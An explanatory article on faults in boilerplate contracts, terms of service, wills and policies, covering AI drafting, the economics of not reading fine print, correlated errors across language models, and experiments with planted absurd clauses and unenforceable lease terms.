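# Errors and hidden clauses in AI-drafted contracts, terms of service, wills and policies

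## What boilerplate is and how AI now drafts it

Boilerplate is standard text that people reuse across many documents with little or no change. The word first meant the rolled steel used to make boilers. The newspaper trade then used it for the metal printing plates of ready-made columns that suppliers sent to small local papers. Lawyers now use it for the stock clauses of a contract, such as those on notices, governing law and limits on liability. Some also use it disparagingly for fine print that favours whoever wrote it. A standard-form contract is a narrower category, a contract that one side writes and offers to many people on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. Both are now drafted by language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write text by predicting what comes next. Few of the people bound by such text read it, so an error, a missing exception or a clause that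 someone slipped in on purpose can take effect unnoticed.

Legal definitions of boilerplate mostly depend on whether the parties negotiated the text. UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental body that publishes model principles for commercial contracts, defines standard terms as provisions that one party prepares in advance for general and repeated use, and actually uses without negotiating them. Similarly, under the European Union's directive on unfair consumer terms (consolidated version, 2022), a term does not count as individually negotiated if the seller drafted it in advance and the consumer therefore had no influence on its substance. *The Hidden Roles of Boilerplate and Standard-Form Contracts* instead defines boilerplate by importance, as whatever is ancillary to the main terms of a consumer deal. For wills, *Boilerplate and Default Rules in Wills Law* (Weisbord and Horton, 2018) uses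 the word for text that drafters copy wholesale from other documents and that the person signing is unlikely to notice.

In a supply contract between two businesses, the parties bargain over price, quantity and delivery, and the rest is boilerplate from one side's form or sometimes both. If the buyer's order and the supplier's confirmation each carry standard terms, the contract under the UNIDROIT principles consists of what the parties agreed plus whatever standard terms the two forms have in common, unless one side objects in time. The parties can therefore be bound by standard terms that nobody has ever seen together in a single document. An online service's terms are the clearest example of a standard-form contract, since the user can't change them and only clicks "I agree". American courts usually treat that click as assent even if the user read none of the terms, according to *Artificial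 Incompetence?*, a law-review note on AI and contracts.

Wills are full of boilerplate, even though a will has no other party and so is not a standard-form contract. Estate lawyers keep form books with blocks of text to paste in, and a North Carolina court remarked as early as 1795 that one such block, the direction to pay the dead person's "just debts", appeared in almost all wills. An organisation's policy, say on expenses or data protection, is often not a contract either. The organisation can rewrite it alone, but staff must follow it, and its author may well have started from another organisation's policy.

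### From template to signature

Suppose a food company wants to buy cardboard boxes from a new supplier. A lawyer or contracts analyst there starts by picking a template, which is either a stored master text or an earlier document. *Artificial Incompetence?* reports that corporate law firms normally start with a standard form from prior deals. *The Form Is Copy-and-Pasted, and So Is Everything Else*, a post on Adams Drafting by a specialist in contract drafting, emphasizes copying and pasting more than forms. The difference matters a little, because a master text has an owner, whereas a contract copied from last year includes whatever last year's parties conceded. Either way, the person picking the template could read all of it but usually has no reason to, since it worked before and presumably someone checked it then.

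A colleague in purchasing now fills in the names, prices, volumes and delivery dates, focusing on those blanks. The company's lawyer then adapts the draft and could read all of it, but spends the available hour on whatever is unusual about the supplier or the goods. Hwang (2022), who interviewed in-house dealmakers, argues that the leading explanations of why contracts are incomplete overlook how companies build their deals internally. *The Form Knows Best* (Chowdhury, Chudkowski and Gulati, 2025), which draws on more than 170 interviews with senior deal lawyers, suggests that many provisions are historical artefacts of inherited forms and production pressure.

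The draft goes to the supplier, whose lawyer has the best reason to read it through, since the other side wrote it. The lawyer sends back a redline, which marks every change between two versions, and drafts may go back and forth several times. By then the business people have often left the negotiation, and the lawyers settle most of the remaining points alone. *Prompts and Large Language Models* (Wang, 2024) describes junior lawyers listing the changes in tables, with the reason for each. A redline saves work because the reader can skip everything unmarked. For the same reason, it is a poor way to find a fault that was in the template from the start, since text that neither side changes is never marked, however many rounds there are.

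Clients often sign without a full legal understanding of what changed along the way, according to *Artificial Incompetence?*. A director who signs relies on the lawyer, who relies on whoever wrote the template, possibly a stranger working on a quite different deal.

The chain is shorter for the other documents, and people have fewer chances to read them. Users of an online service are involved only at the end, when they click to accept the terms. Employees tick a box to confirm that they have seen the policy. People making a will sometimes read several drafts, but Weisbord and Horton point out that boilerplate tends to govern matters unlikely to catch their eye, such as who pays the mortgage or the death taxes.

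### How a language model produces a clause

A language model can now enter this chain at any point. Its developers train it on a large body of text to estimate which words are likely to follow a passage. When a user asks for a clause excusing late delivery, for example, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each word fragment). The system adds one of the likelier candidates to the text, then repeats the calculation on the longer text. After "events beyond its reasonable", nearly all the probability falls on "control". Further training, in which people rate the model's answers, makes it better at following instructions. Newer systems can also check and revise a draft in several passes, though each pass works in the same way. The process does not include looking up approved clauses or current law unless the surrounding software supplies them, which some products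 do by adding passages from a trusted collection to the prompt.

This way of writing favours the usual terms. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, took real signed contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked language models to predict it from the remaining text. The models were right 88% of the time. They were nearly perfect where the hidden term was commercially normal, and right about 60% of the time where the parties had chosen something idiosyncratic. The study tested prediction, not drafting, but it is reasonable to expect that a model drafting without instructions to the contrary will also tend to supply the market's usual term. That is mostly useful for boilerplate, but it becomes a problem when the deal is unusual in some respect that the prompt leaves out. The result will not look odd, because clauses from language models appear polished and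 complete, as *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) observes, even though drafting quality involves much more than fluency.

How much the model can alter depends on the job. When it writes from scratch, every word is new. *Artificial Incompetence?* gives two hypothetical examples. In one, two business partners without legal training ask ChatGPT for a contract, read it without understanding it, and sign. In the other, a lawyer asks for a first draft instead of using a form from an old deal. The lawyer may see little practical difference between the two, but unlike the old form, the new draft has no history, so there is no approved version to compare it with.

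Filling a fixed template is a much older use of software. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, notes that earlier drafting systems followed rules and relied on fixed templates. Today, a model may extract names, dates and prices from an email, or choose among clauses a lawyer has approved, and the software then inserts them into text the model cannot change. The model can still enter a wrong date or choose the wrong clause, but this is the only one of the three uses designed to keep the approved wording unchanged. Any fault already in the template therefore remains too.

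When a model edits an existing contract, it may also change clauses the user didn't ask it to change. Some tools confine the model to the selected passage and show its changes as a redline. But if a user asks for a change to the payment terms and the model returns the whole contract, it has generated every clause again, and the user can only be sure the other clauses are the same by comparing them with the original. Software can help with the comparison. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes a method that splits a template into its key concepts, uses a model to test whether the contract contains each one, and then runs the test in reverse to find what the contract adds.

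Wang suggests that human oversight is necessary for bespoke clauses that shift risk between the parties, but may be less critical for AI-generated boilerplate such as a governing-law provision. This seems too relaxed, because the governing-law provision determines which country's rules apply to all the other clauses, and therefore whether a limit on liability is valid.

### Four kinds of fault

A fault is any clause that departs, accidentally or deliberately, from what the parties or the law require. The table gives an invented example of each kind, one from each of the four documents. In the expenses policy, clause 3 gives staff 60 days to make a claim.

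| Kind of fault | Sound version | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or contradictory term (expenses policy) | "Finance will reject any claim that arrives after the 60 days in clause 3." | "Finance will reject any claim that arrives after the 30 days in clause 3." |
| Missing carve-out (will) | "My executor shall pay my debts from the residue of my estate, except that whoever takes my house takes it with its mortgage." | "My executor shall pay my debts from the residue of my estate." |
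| Unenforceable term (online service) | "We may raise the price on 30 days' notice, and you may cancel free of charge before the rise takes effect." | "We may raise the price at any time without notice, and you may not cancel during your contract." |
| Planted clause (supply contract) | "Once a year the supplier may raise its prices by no more than the rise in the consumer price index." | "Once a year the supplier may raise its prices by no less than the rise in the consumer price index." |

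The faulty line in the expenses policy makes sense on its own, so a reader has to compare it with clause 3 to catch the error. Simpler cases involve a single wrong term, such as a party's name left over from the last deal.

A carve-out is an exception to a general clause, such as the familiar one that excludes fraud from a cap on liability. A missing carve-out is hard to notice because the text that is there contains no error. Weisbord and Horton calculate the amounts in a case much like the one in the table. A mother leaves her house to her son and everything else to her daughter, and dies with a $50,000 mortgage on the house and $300,000 in cash. If the son inherits the mortgage with the house, the daughter receives $300,000. If the mortgage must be paid from the residue (whatever remains after the specific gifts), the son gets the house free of debt and the daughter receives $250,000.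 American courts have never agreed on how much weight to give a general instruction to pay debts against the now common presumption that whoever inherits the house also takes on its mortgage.

An unenforceable term is one a court would refuse to apply. According to the European Commission's *Unfair contract terms directive* page, a standard term does not bind consumers if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to their detriment. The faulty price clause would very probably be unenforceable under this rule, but it remains on the website, and subscribers who think it is valid may keep paying.

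A planted clause is one that someone inserts on purpose, for gain or to test whether anyone reads the document. In this example, one changed word turns a ceiling on price rises into a floor. Telling whether the supplier intended this or a drafter made a mistake would take a record of who made the change and when. *Contractual Landmines*, a study of the bond contracts under which governments borrow, sorts faults by origin into deliberate changes that raise the creditor's risk of not being paid, blatant drafting errors, and unsuitable terms that drafters carelessly imported from corporate deals. The four kinds in the table can overlap. For example, a planted clause may also be unenforceable, because under the UNIDROIT principles a standard term that the other party could not reasonably have expected has no effect unless that party expressly accepts it.

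### Why a fault can go unnoticed for years

Errors in the main terms of a contract show up almost at once. A wrong price, for example, will appear on the first invoice. Most boilerplate applies only if something further happens, such as a party defaulting, a shipment causing injury or the two sides ending up in court. Until then the clause has no effect, so in practice a faulty version looks the same as a sound one. ACC Docket's *Boilerplate Blunders*, written for company lawyers, describes how a dispute exposes an unclear or contradictory clause. Law Gazette's *Contract Hazards*, a review of a book by Stephen Choi, Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott on faulty clauses, repeats their comparison of these clauses to landmines that go off if the parties fall out.

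A will takes effect at death, when the one person who could have explained or corrected its wording is gone. Robert Paulson of New Jersey signed a short, professionally drafted will in 2010, leaving a house to his daughter and the rest to his wife, and died five years later. State law presumes that whoever receives a house also takes on its mortgage and the taxes on it. A stock paragraph in Paulson's will required the executor to pay debts and taxes from the estate, which could have shifted both to his wife. Weisbord and Horton, who found the will in county records, think he probably never read that paragraph.

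The same problem caused an actual loss in the estate of Charles Kuralt, a CBS News journalist. His 1994 will left the residue to his wife and children and required all death taxes to be paid from it. This did little harm while they were the main beneficiaries. In 1997 he signed an amendment giving land in Montana to a longtime mistress his wife did not know about. Despite strong evidence that he did not realise who would pay the tax on that gift, the Montana Supreme Court enforced the 1994 clause, and his widow and children paid the tax.

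A long period without trouble also makes a template look better than it is. If a company has used the same supply contract two hundred times and no supplier has defaulted, the default clause is untested, even though the company's lawyers will naturally regard the text as proven.

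## Why it can be rational not to read, and what cheap drafting changes

A lawyer who trusts an old template because nothing has gone wrong yet is relying on a rough version of an argument that economists have made more carefully. Two studies from 1979 explain why standard text might be decent even though hardly anyone reads it. In one, sellers have to please the few buyers who do read. In the other, experience should gradually drive out clauses that cost their users money. Both explanations depend on conditions that a language model changes.

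### A few careful buyers

Schwartz and Wilde (1979), in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information*, asked when uninformed consumers need the law's help. They pointed out that a shop cannot easily tell careful customers from careless ones, and that "it would often be too expensive to draft different contracts" for each group. If enough customers compare offers, the shop must therefore give everyone the deal that keeps the careful ones. Later writers call this the informed-minority argument.

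The share of comparison shoppers needed to keep prices competitive depends on how much a seller gains by overcharging. In their example, a clothes dryer costs a firm $200 to supply, and fixed costs add $200 per dryer at the most efficient volume, so the competitive price is $400. Buyers would pay at most $500. A firm that charges $500 makes $300 per dryer towards its fixed costs instead of $200, so it breaks even if it keeps two thirds of its customers. Overcharging therefore loses money if more than a third of buyers visit a second shop. In general, the share must be at least 1 − F/(s(P − v)), where F is the firm's fixed costs, s its most efficient volume, P the most that buyers would pay and v the cost of supplying one more unit. Here that is 1 − 200/300, or one third.

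That result is about prices. Schwartz and Wilde accept that terms are harder to compare, and that the shoppers whose comparisons keep prices down can miss a clause in fine print and legal jargon. If more than a third of the comparison shoppers in a market like the one for dryers ignore terms, Schwartz and Wilde would presume that such a clause is as bad as a monopolist could make it. They also assume that careful and careless buyers want much the same terms, and they leave out individually negotiated sales, such as new-car sales, where the seller gets to know the customer.

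Far fewer than one in three customers actually read the terms. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) found that one or two in every thousand online software shoppers opened the licence. If 1,000 shoppers each decide independently, the chance that at least one opens it is 63% at the lower rate (1 − 0.999^1000) and 86% at the higher. So somebody probably opens it, but that person must also find the clause and understand it. *Read But Not Understood?*, a study of home insurance, treats understanding as a separate problem from reading, with separate remedies. The reader must then penalize the seller, usually by buying elsewhere.

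Suppose a seller earns $40 on each customer, and a one-sided clause adds $1 per customer. If two customers in a thousand leave because of the clause, the seller loses $80 and gains $998 from the rest. The clause stops being profitable only when about 2.4% of customers leave, more than ten times the share who opened the licence. Bakos and colleagues made a similar estimate for a real term, a promise of maintenance and support. They concluded that a software company would do better to lose every informed buyer than to offer it, and that this would probably still hold if readers were ten times as common or more. They acknowledge that sellers may still care about their reputations, but that is a different mechanism from losing informed buyers.

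### Clauses that survive

The other argument concerns business contracts, where both sides have lawyers. Smith and Warner (1979), in *On financial contracting*, examined how bond contracts control the conflict between a company's shareholders and its lenders. They expected poor drafting habits to disappear: "harmful heuristics, like harmful mutations, will die out". On this efficient-boilerplate view, a clause that has appeared in a thousand bonds probably works well, and a lawyer can reasonably skip it. *Contractual Landmines* quotes the line to dispute it, having found many harmful clauses in current government bonds.

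A bad clause disappears only if someone suffers a loss from it, traces the loss to the wording, and changes the text used to draft the next contract. The dormant clauses described earlier do no visible harm for years, so during that time nobody has a loss to trace. Prices don't reliably reveal bad clauses either. Buccola and Hoffman, in *Precedent Terms*, interviewed people in the market for loans to heavily indebted companies. A common clause in these loans caps how much more interest the borrower may pay on later loans than on the present one. Raising the cap from 0.25 to 0.75 percentage points clearly exposes the lenders to more risk, but nobody can say what the change is worth, so it doesn't affect the loan's interest rate. Instead, the parties argue about what recent deals contained.

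Bad clauses are sometimes corrected. *Consequential Damages Clauses* (2024) reports widespread reform of poorly drafted exclusions of certain losses in company takeovers. The reform followed, and perhaps resulted from, a campaign by senior practitioners to educate their colleagues. This only partly supports Smith and Warner, because the reform may have depended on people who read the clause, understood the fault and spent years telling others.

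The same process may work less well for text from language models. The models learn from contracts that people actually used, so they start from wording that has survived, but common wording has not necessarily been tested, and corrections also have to reach the model. When a court reads a clause against its drafter, a law firm can amend its template the same day. A model will keep producing the old wording until its developer retrains it or a user tells it not to, and the lawyer who lost the case may not even know that a model wrote the clause.

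### When reading pays

Without either reassurance, people have to decide for themselves whether a document is worth reading. Let p be the chance that it contains a fault, d the chance that reading finds the fault, h the harm if the fault goes unnoticed, and c the cost of reading. Reading is worthwhile only if p × d × h is greater than c.

Suppose a lawyer charges $300 to spend an hour reading a contract and finds 70% of faults. Suppose also that a fault causes an average loss of $50,000, for example because the clause would cost $1 million in a dispute but comes into play in only one contract in twenty. Reading then pays only when p, the chance that the contract contains such a fault, is above 300 ÷ (0.7 × 50,000), or about 0.86%. Below that, a sensible company signs without reading, even though it knows that some of its documents are faulty.

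This has an odd consequence when drafting improves. The table applies the rule to three levels of drafting quality.

| Chance of a fault in the draft | Expected saving from reading one document | Does reading at $300 pay? | Faulty documents signed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $700 | Yes | 6 |
| 0.8% | $280 | No | 8 |
| 0.5% | $175 | No | 5 |

When the chance of a fault falls from 2% to 0.8%, the company stops reading and signs more faulty documents than before. This is rational because its total cost per document, counting both reading and undetected faults, falls from $600 to $400. But anyone who judged the new drafting tool by the quality of its drafts would overestimate the improvement in what people sign. Even when the chance of a fault falls to 0.5%, a quarter of the original rate, the number of faulty documents signed per 1,000 falls only from six to five.

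The sums also hold only if whoever pays for the reading bears the harm. A company that issues an expenses policy or online terms often does not. If it bears only a tenth of the $50,000, reading is worthwhile for it only when p exceeds about 8.6%, however much the clause costs its staff or customers.

### One fault in ten thousand documents

So far we have assumed that faults in different documents are independent, which is seldom true of boilerplate. If 10,000 documents each have a 0.5% chance of a fault and the faults are independent, the expected number of faulty documents is 50. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results stray from the average, is √(10,000 × 0.005 × 0.995), or about 7, so the total will nearly always be between 30 and 70.

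Now suppose that all 10,000 documents come from one template, which has a 0.5% chance of containing the fault. The expected number of faulty documents is still 50, but the actual number will be either zero, with 99.5% probability, or 10,000. The standard deviation is about 705. At $50,000 per faulty document, the expected loss is $2.5 million whether the faults are independent or shared. A company could budget for that if the faults were independent, but with a shared template it has a 0.5% chance of losing $500 million.

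The shared fault is much cheaper to prevent, though. Reading every document costs $3 million and saves an expected $1.75 million, so it loses money whether the faults are independent or shared. Reading the template once costs $300 and saves the same amount, because correcting the fault there removes it from every copy. The template would be worth reading even if the chance of a fault were one in a million.

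A company that owns a template has a clear reason to read it. But if 10,000 separate firms each use the same text once, each firm compares the $300 cost of reading it with its own $175 share of the benefit, and none of them reads it. Anyone who does take on the job will find nothing 99.5% of the time, which is discouraging.

### What changes when drafting costs almost nothing

Contracts have always left things out, partly because writing everything down costs money. AEI's *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract?*, a think-tank commentary, describes an economic model in which an incomplete contract is the best choice, including for high-stakes deals, when foreseeing and wording each contingency costs even a little. If software cuts those costs, the same logic favours longer contracts that cover more situations.

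Suppose each clause has a 0.01% chance of a fault. A document of 50 clauses then has about a 0.5% chance of containing one, and a document of 100 clauses about 1%. The longer document also takes twice as long to read, so the decision not to read stays the same while the expected loss doubles. This calculation leaves out contradictions between clauses, and the number of pairs that could conflict rises from 1,225 to 4,950 when the document doubles in length. *Loopholes in Complex Contracts* discusses a loan to the clothing retailer J. Crew with a loophole that let value move to a subsidiary outside the loan's restrictions. The clause responsible was one of 21 exceptions in a single section, and that section was only one of several routes for moving value to such a subsidiary.

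Cheap drafting also removes the reason to give everyone the same text. In *The New Era of Lawyerless Contracting*, Nenadic (2026) expects language models to draft individual contracts at very large scale, which he calls "mass personalization", though he notes that evidence on how people use them for contracts is still scarce. Schwartz and Wilde's argument depended on the expense of writing separate contracts. If each customer's terms differ slightly, a careful buyer who rejects a clause may get it removed only from their own contract. Without a template, people also can't save effort by reading it once. By contrast, Nenadic reports that close to a million apps use Apple's default App Store licence, so a single careful reader of that licence could help a very large number of people.

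A tailored contract can also suit its parties worse than a standard one. Mik (2026) warns in *Contractual Deepfakes* that models may produce contracts that are enforceable but unsuitable for the transaction. If the contract is unique, the parties can't learn about the problem from other people who have used it.

Even when the wording differs, however, documents can share faults if the same few models write most of them. The evidence for this comes from forecasting, not contracts. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents built on one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters, and together did slightly worse than one agent alone. Changing supplier may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions about events and found correlations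 of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some correlation is unavoidable, because surprising events mislead every forecaster. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) adjusted for the agreement expected from accuracy alone and still found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Those figures may not hold for contract clauses, but a much weaker correlation would still matter. With a correlation of just 0.01 between any two of the 10,000 documents, the standard deviation rises from 7 to about 71. A firm checking its own handful of contracts would never detect a correlation that small. It couldn't find the fault by searching for shared wording either, because the fault would come from a tendency of the model and appear in different words each time.

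### The case that AI makes reading cheap

The obvious objection to the argument above is that it holds the cost of reading at $300, when the technology that writes the contracts can also read them. Suppose an AI reviewer costs $5 per document and finds half the faults, fewer than the lawyer does. Reading is then worthwhile whenever p is above 0.02%. For the 10,000 documents with a 0.5% chance of a fault, the company spends $50,000 and saves an expected $1.25 million, even if every fault is independent. Companies already use such tools on a large scale. Bloomberg Government's *Generative AI Changes the Contract Game. Not Using It Is Risky* describes a software company whose legal team used AI to analyse 17,000 contracts in days instead of months. However, the team did so after a major service failure, when it already had a reason to look.

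False alarms add to the cost, because a person has to check each one. If the reviewer wrongly flags 20% of sound documents and a lawyer spends an hour on each, the cost rises by about $60 per document. With these figures, the review would still be worth its cost until the false-alarm rate reached about 40%, so the case for cheap reading holds up fairly well even with a mediocre reviewer.

AI review is worth less when the reviewer resembles the drafter. If similar models wrote and checked a document, the faults left in it will tend to be ones that both miss, which lowers d, the rule's term for the chance that the reviewer finds the faults actually present. If d falls from 50% to 5%, the expected saving drops from $125 to $12.50 per document, and a false-alarm rate above 2.5% is enough to make the review cost more than it saves. A company would not notice, because a reviewer that misses the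 same faults as the drafter reports nothing, just as it would if the documents were sound.

Consumers have more to gain, since long and difficult text is a large part of their problem. Arbel's study of contract readability found that contracts are substantially harder to read than other texts and that consumer contracts have become harder to read over time. In *How Smart are Smart Readers?*, Arbel and Becher (2025) tested language models that simplify consumer contracts and privacy policies. The models cut the length by 66.9% and the reading time by 14 minutes 41 seconds, and brought college-level text down to a fifth-grade reading level, without losing much essential information. In *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers*, published in The Regulatory Review, Arbel and Becher suggest that automated reading could solve the problem of unread terms without government intervention.

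Even so, a summary may not be worth the time it takes to read. If reading time fell in proportion to length, the summary would take about seven minutes, worth roughly $2.40 to someone who values an hour at $20. With a 5% chance of a clause that costs $40 and an even chance of noticing it, reading would be worth only $1 on average. Marotta-Wurgler (2011), in *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, found that making software licences easier to open barely increased the number of shoppers who opened them, and concluded that the obstacle was how little people expected to gain. A tool that checks the terms automatically and alerts the user only to serious problems would have better prospects, because the user would spend no time on sound contracts.

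If enough people used such tools, they could revive the informed minority. In the earlier example, only about 2.4% of customers would need to leave over a bad clause. But Arbel (2022) raises the possibility that firms would offer worse terms to people who don't use the tools. Once a seller can recognise the customers whose software reads the contract, and can draft another version for everyone else at almost no cost, the careful buyers no longer protect the rest.

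## How consumers read terms: web logs and planted clauses

The case against relying on a few careful buyers rests largely on one finding, that one or two software shoppers in a thousand opened the licence. This figure comes from a log of what people did, which is better evidence than what they tell researchers. *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) cites a survey of more than 2,000 people in which over four in five claimed to read privacy policies.

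### What browsing records show

Bakos and colleagues used clickstream data, a record of the web pages that a panel of households visits. In the published version of their study, they followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the sites of 90 software companies and counted those who opened the licence. Few did, and most of them read only a small part of it. Their visits to the page lasted about 30 seconds on average, long enough to read roughly 125 words at an ordinary speed. Because comparing products online takes so little effort, Bakos and colleagues concluded that the obstacle was reading and understanding the text, not finding it.

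Plaut and Bartlett (2011) point out in *Blind Consent?* that the log identifies only households, so it can't link the decision not to read to any characteristic of the person who made it. The data are also limited to software and date from 2007.

A shopper who ignores the licence might still read it later, when installing the program. *Do Users Read License Agreements?*, by the usability consultancy MeasuringU, timed that step for 2,500 users of a large company's software. The median user spent six seconds on the licence screen, and at most 8% stayed for the two minutes that even a fast reader would need. These users had agreed to give the company feedback, so they were probably more engaged than ordinary customers.

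Marotta-Wurgler's finding that more prominent licences gain hardly any readers rests on similar data, from 47,399 households that visited 81 software retailers. Some retailers made buyers click to accept the licence, while others only posted it. Buyers were about 0.36 percent more likely to view the licence where they had to accept it. Even if the figure is in percentage points, which would make the effect larger, that is fewer than four extra readers per thousand shoppers.

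Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, then tested whether reading affects purchases. Shoppers who read the licence were equally likely to buy the product however one-sided its terms were. This weakens the informed-minority argument more than the shortage of readers does, because it suggests that even readers don't reject products with one-sided terms. But the finding must rest on few people, and someone who has a licence open for half a minute may not have learned what is in it.

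### Clauses planted to test readers

To test whether people notice bad clauses, which browsing logs can't show, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) asked 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network, in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*. A "quick join" option let them agree to the privacy policy without opening it, and 74% took it. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read. Participants spent a mean of 51 seconds and a median of 14 seconds on them. One clause allowed data sharing with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and employers, and another required users to give up their first-born child as payment for the service. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 98% missed these clauses, and 93% agreed to the terms. The few who declined had spent 90 seconds longer on them.

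In June 2017 they repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 to 86. This time the planted clause required each user to give NameDrop a kidney within six months and pay for the surgery. Of the participants, 417 (83.4%) accepted the terms. Participants spent a mean of 81 seconds and a median of 32 seconds on the terms, which take at least 16 minutes to read. They also said they had spent 12 to 13 minutes reading the terms of real social networks when they joined.

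Here, "missed" means only that a participant didn't mention a planted clause when Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked for any concerns about the terms or the privacy policy. They asked this after participants had accepted or declined, and coders counted the answers that mentioned one. Four of the 500 participants mentioned the organ clause. One mentioned a clause in the privacy policy that let NameDrop switch on users' cameras and microphones, and nobody mentioned the NSA. The student experiment appears to have used the same kind of count.

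This measure probably overstates how many people failed to notice the kidney clause, because it counts someone who saw the clause, took it for a joke and didn't type a comment as having missed it. Although 83 people declined the terms, only four people in the whole sample named the clause. The other refusals may have had nothing to do with it, since those who declined had spent no longer reading than those who accepted.

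The reading times are stronger evidence. Of the 500 participants, 360 spent a minute or less on terms that ran to 4,741 words. At 300 words a minute, the top of the normal range, they could have read at most about 6% of the text, so most of them must have missed the clause unless they happened to land on it. But they had little reason to be careful, because they believed they were evaluating a site before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards.

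Companies have run similar tests on their own customers, with weaker methods. For two weeks in the summer of 2017, Purple, a Wi-Fi provider, included a clause in its terms that let it demand 1,000 hours of community service, such as cleaning festival toilets and hugging stray cats. Hospitality Net's *Be careful when accepting terms for free WiFi* (2017), which reproduces Purple's press release, reports that 22,275 people accepted and that one of them claimed the prize for spotting the clause. The single claim doesn't show how many others noticed the clause and went online anyway. Purple also used the announcement to promote its compliance with new European privacy rules, and had good reason to publicise the most striking number.

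On April Fool's Day in 2010, the British games retailer GameStation added a clause that gave it an option on its customers' immortal souls. According to an NPR article on KQED, GameStation had ticked the box in advance and gave a voucher to anyone who opted out. Customers who did nothing agreed by default, so it is unclear how many missed the clause and how many saw it but didn't bother to opt out. The article also mentions six Londoners who signed away their eldest child for Wi-Fi access. The Wi-Fi provider said the clause was probably unenforceable.

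The travel insurance seller Squaremouth tried the opposite approach in 2019, when it hid a $10,000 prize in a policy for the first customer to report it. A schoolteacher in Georgia claimed the money within about a day. This shows that at least one customer read the policy, but because the contest ended with the first winner, it can't show what share of the others would have found the offer.

Most of the planted terms in these tests, apart from Squaremouth's, are absurd, which is a weakness. Signers risk nothing by accepting such a term, because nobody expects a company to try to collect a kidney, and those who notice it may trust the courts to strike it out. An ordinary bad clause, such as automatic renewal at a higher price, would give readers a real reason to object but would be much harder to notice. An experiment with absurd clauses may therefore overestimate both how readily people accept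 terms they have seen and how often they would notice a realistic bad clause.

### Why people click without reading

Few students seem to skip reading online agreements because they trust the courts to protect them. Plaut and Bartlett asked 182 American undergraduates how they usually deal with these agreements and why. About 80% said they didn't really read anything, and the median student accepted 98% of the agreements. Nearly a third of the non-readers said that agreements are too long, and about 30% that they all say the same thing. Nearly a fifth said they had no choice, and about as many said the terms were irrelevant. Almost none mentioned that a court might refuse to enforce the terms, and very few said the language was incomprehensible. But when asked directly, non-readers put the chance that a court would enforce an agreement against them at 56%, compared with 75% among readers,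 so doubts about enforcement may matter somewhat more than their explanations suggest.

Students who thought the agreements were all the same had little basis for that belief. The iTunes users among them answered about two of six questions on the iTunes terms correctly, and those who said they read agreements did barely better. Sixty-one percent of the students said such agreements do not let the seller collect and share information about them, although the agreements commonly do.

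Plaut and Bartlett then tested whether changing these beliefs changes behaviour. They built a music website, told students that they were testing its usability, and recorded how long each student spent on its terms. The analysis covers 240 students. The experiment varied the length of the terms, shown either in full or as a bullet-point summary that linked to the full text, and also varied a note above them. Compared with the full text under a standard note, a note saying that the terms differed from those of other sites added about 62 seconds of reading. A note saying that users could change the terms added 24 seconds, and one saying that the terms were relevant to them added 14. Notes saying that most people read the terms, or that a reputable company stood behind the site, made no significant difference.

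Extra reading time didn't improve understanding much. On a quiz where guessing would score about 43%, students who had the full text averaged 57% whichever note they saw, while students with the short version averaged 69%. Students with the short version were also more likely to decline the terms, making up ten of the 13 who did. Nobody declined when the site offered to change the terms for a fee. Nine students accepted that offer, most of them to stop the site from sharing their data.

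These participants were undergraduates on an unfamiliar site, so the number of seconds probably wouldn't be exactly the same for other people or sites. In the second NameDrop experiment, 39 of the 500 older adults also complained about the policies' length and 16 about their complexity, and others wrote that they were in a hurry to sign up.

The results support the view that people weigh whether reading the terms is worthwhile. Students who enjoyed demanding mental work were no more likely to read than others, which counts against the idea that people skip terms because they dislike mental effort. Students read more when they had a reason to expect something new.

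### Void lease clauses that tenants obey

People do turn to the text when something goes wrong. The legal scholar Meirav Furth-Matzkin has studied what happens when the text misstates the law. For *On the Unexpected Use of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (2017), she collected 70 home leases from the Boston area and found that 51 of them (73%) contained at least one unenforceable term. Landlords, agents and tenants supplied the leases, and the tenants were mostly students, so the sample may not represent the whole market. A review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell adds that individual landlords used such clauses more often than commercial landlords did, perhaps because they didn't know the law. The practice also seems to have grown, according to Axios' *Landlords are inserting more illegal terms in leases, study finds* (2021). It describes what was then the largest study of housing leases,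 which found a sharp rise over 20 years in unenforceable clauses that work against tenants.

Furth-Matzkin also surveyed 279 Massachusetts tenants. Of those who had had a problem with their rental, 51% said they looked at the lease because of it. Almost half of the tenants relied on the lease alone to learn their rights.

*The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (Furth-Matzkin, 2019) reports three experiments with Massachusetts residents. Each participant read and signed a lease. The leases differed only in whether they accepted the landlord's liability for damage caused by negligence, disclaimed it, or didn't mention it. Participants then imagined that they had reported a leaking roof, the landlord had done nothing for two months, and rain had ruined their television, which would cost $200 to repair. Under Massachusetts law the landlord must pay, and a lease can't change that.

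| Response | Participants in experiment | Lease accepts liability | Silent lease | Void disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay for the damage themselves | 397 | 2% | 16% | 23% |
| Would contact the landlord | 397 | 71% | 48% | 42% |
| Believed the landlord must pay | 105 | 89% | 72% | 32% |
| Searched the web for the answer | 105 | 66% | 91% | 57% |
| Would pay themselves, with no legal information | 405 | 3% | 13% | 22% |
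| Would pay themselves, after an accurate statement of the law | 405 | 2% | 3% | 5% |

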